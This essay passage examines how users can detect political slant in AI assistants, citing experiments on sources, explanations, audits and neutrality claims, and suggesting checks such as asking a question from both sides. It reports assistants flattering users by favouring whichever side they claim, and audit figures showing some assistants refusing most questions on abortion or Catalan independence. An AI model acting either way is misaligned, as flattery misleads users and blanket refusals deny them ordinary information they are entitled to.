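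The two-assistant version of the GPT-4o trials is more encouraging because it compared people's perceptions with their performance. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes a related design in which one product offers several personas with different perspectives, but it describes the effects of differing personas as understudied. Each persona could still flatter the user in its own way.

### Sources and explanations

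Sources have passed the gap test, though only on factual questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 Americans hard yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

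| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

People initially agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers chose questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, shifting the difference by 16 points in favor of right answers. Explanations raised agreement with both. Assistants nearly always explain their answers, so their ordinary replies already include something that makes people rely more on errors.

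Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who were shown sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. Merely showing sources made participants more confident in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong.

Not every addition to an answer has this effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment unrelated to politics, varied how much of an AI's evidence people saw. The AI's advice was correct 75% of the time. Across the whole experiment, people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7% of all cases, so they followed about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the incorrect advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good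 advice from bad, much like the general warning in the invented example.

Kim and colleagues' sources were real and mostly accurate, and a reader could check Theta's answer against them. Slant is harder to check, because the sources behind an answer on tariffs might all be accurate but come from the same side. To detect slant, a reader would need to know who published each source and what the other side's sources contain.

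A label could supply the first of these. It would be most useful for sites that look like local newspapers but have political backers, which chatbots almost never identified as partisan in NewsGuard's test. It is still unclear whether such labels improve how users rely on political answers. The headline experiments do not settle this because both chatbots displayed badges, so there was no group without them for comparison.

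### Audits and claims of neutrality

Published independent audits would give users information they cannot gather themselves. Audits also put pressure on companies, which may matter more than their direct effect on readers. The audits by The Washington Post, the Swedish researchers and others measured models, but did not test whether showing users the results led them to rely on the right answers. Audits are therefore a reasonable but unproven remedy for misplaced trust.

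How the result is presented would matter a great deal. DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages worked like a crude audit label, and people who read them resisted accurate economic arguments. A label such as "leans left" might make Republicans discount everything an assistant writes, while Democrats might trust it as much as before or more. Both groups' trust would then depend on their politics instead of the quality of the assistant's answers.

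One score per product would also hide differences between topics. In Timoneda's audit, GPT refused to answer on abortion 7% of the time, Grok 85% and Claude 92%. On Catalan independence, the rates were 0% for GPT, 35% for DeepSeek and 96% for Claude. On climate change, GPT, Grok and Claude never refused. A user who wants to know how an assistant handles abortion would learn little from an average of these figures. Reporting slant by topic and by task would fit Lee and See's idea of specificity, though few people would read a long table before asking a question.

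An experiment on hiring suggests that telling users an AI product is neutral may backfire. According to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, Baumler and Piercy had nearly 250 people complete an online job application exercise and accepted or rejected them. Some participants read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. This claim made a human manager seem fairer, but when the decision-maker was an algorithm, it made the process seem less fair than making no claim did.

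Job applicants have more at stake than people asking about tariffs, and they may object to the algorithm for reasons unrelated to bias. Piercy thinks people feel that machines do not understand them. The same claim about ChatGPT might do less damage, or none.

But a general claim of neutrality cannot pass the gap test, whether or not people believe it. It will change users' reliance on balanced and slanted answers in the same direction, up if they believe the claim and down if they find it suspicious. To get users to rely more on balanced answers than on slanted ones, a company would have to tell them something specific to each answer. Baumler and Piercy found that applicants responded well to a reason for the decision, such as a qualification they lacked. An assistant could similarly tell a user that its answer covers only the economic effects of tariffs and leaves out national security.

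Government rules do not yet fill this gap. The US purchasing guidance requires companies to give documents to federal agencies, which does little to help someone using an assistant at home.

### What a user can do now

The simplest check is to ask the same question from the other side. A woman deciding how to vote on a minimum-wage measure might ask for the main considerations twice, saying first that she supports the measure and then that she opposes it. She should use a new conversation each time and turn off the assistant's memory if she can, because otherwise the second answer may reflect what she wrote the first time.

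If each answer favours the side she claimed to be on, the assistant is probably adapting to her. If both favour a higher wage, the assistant may have a fixed lean, or the evidence may support a higher wage. Either way, she can find what each answer left out by listing the arguments that appear only in the other.

A user can try a simple version of the auditors' paired requests by asking an assistant for the arguments on each side of an issue. The two answers may differ by chance, so she should repeat the test if much depends on the result. She should also compare the lists of arguments rather than judge which answer seems fairer, because people tend to call a one-sided answer fair when they agree with it. It is not yet known whether users who make a habit of this rely on better answers.

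She can also ask what a well-informed opponent would say the answer left out, and open the sources for any fact that could change her vote. Of these habits, opening sources has the best experimental support, at least for facts. Asking a second assistant may also help if the two do not share a slant. For a decision that matters to her, she could read each side's official campaign statements, which are openly partisan, because each campaign has good reason to include its best points.
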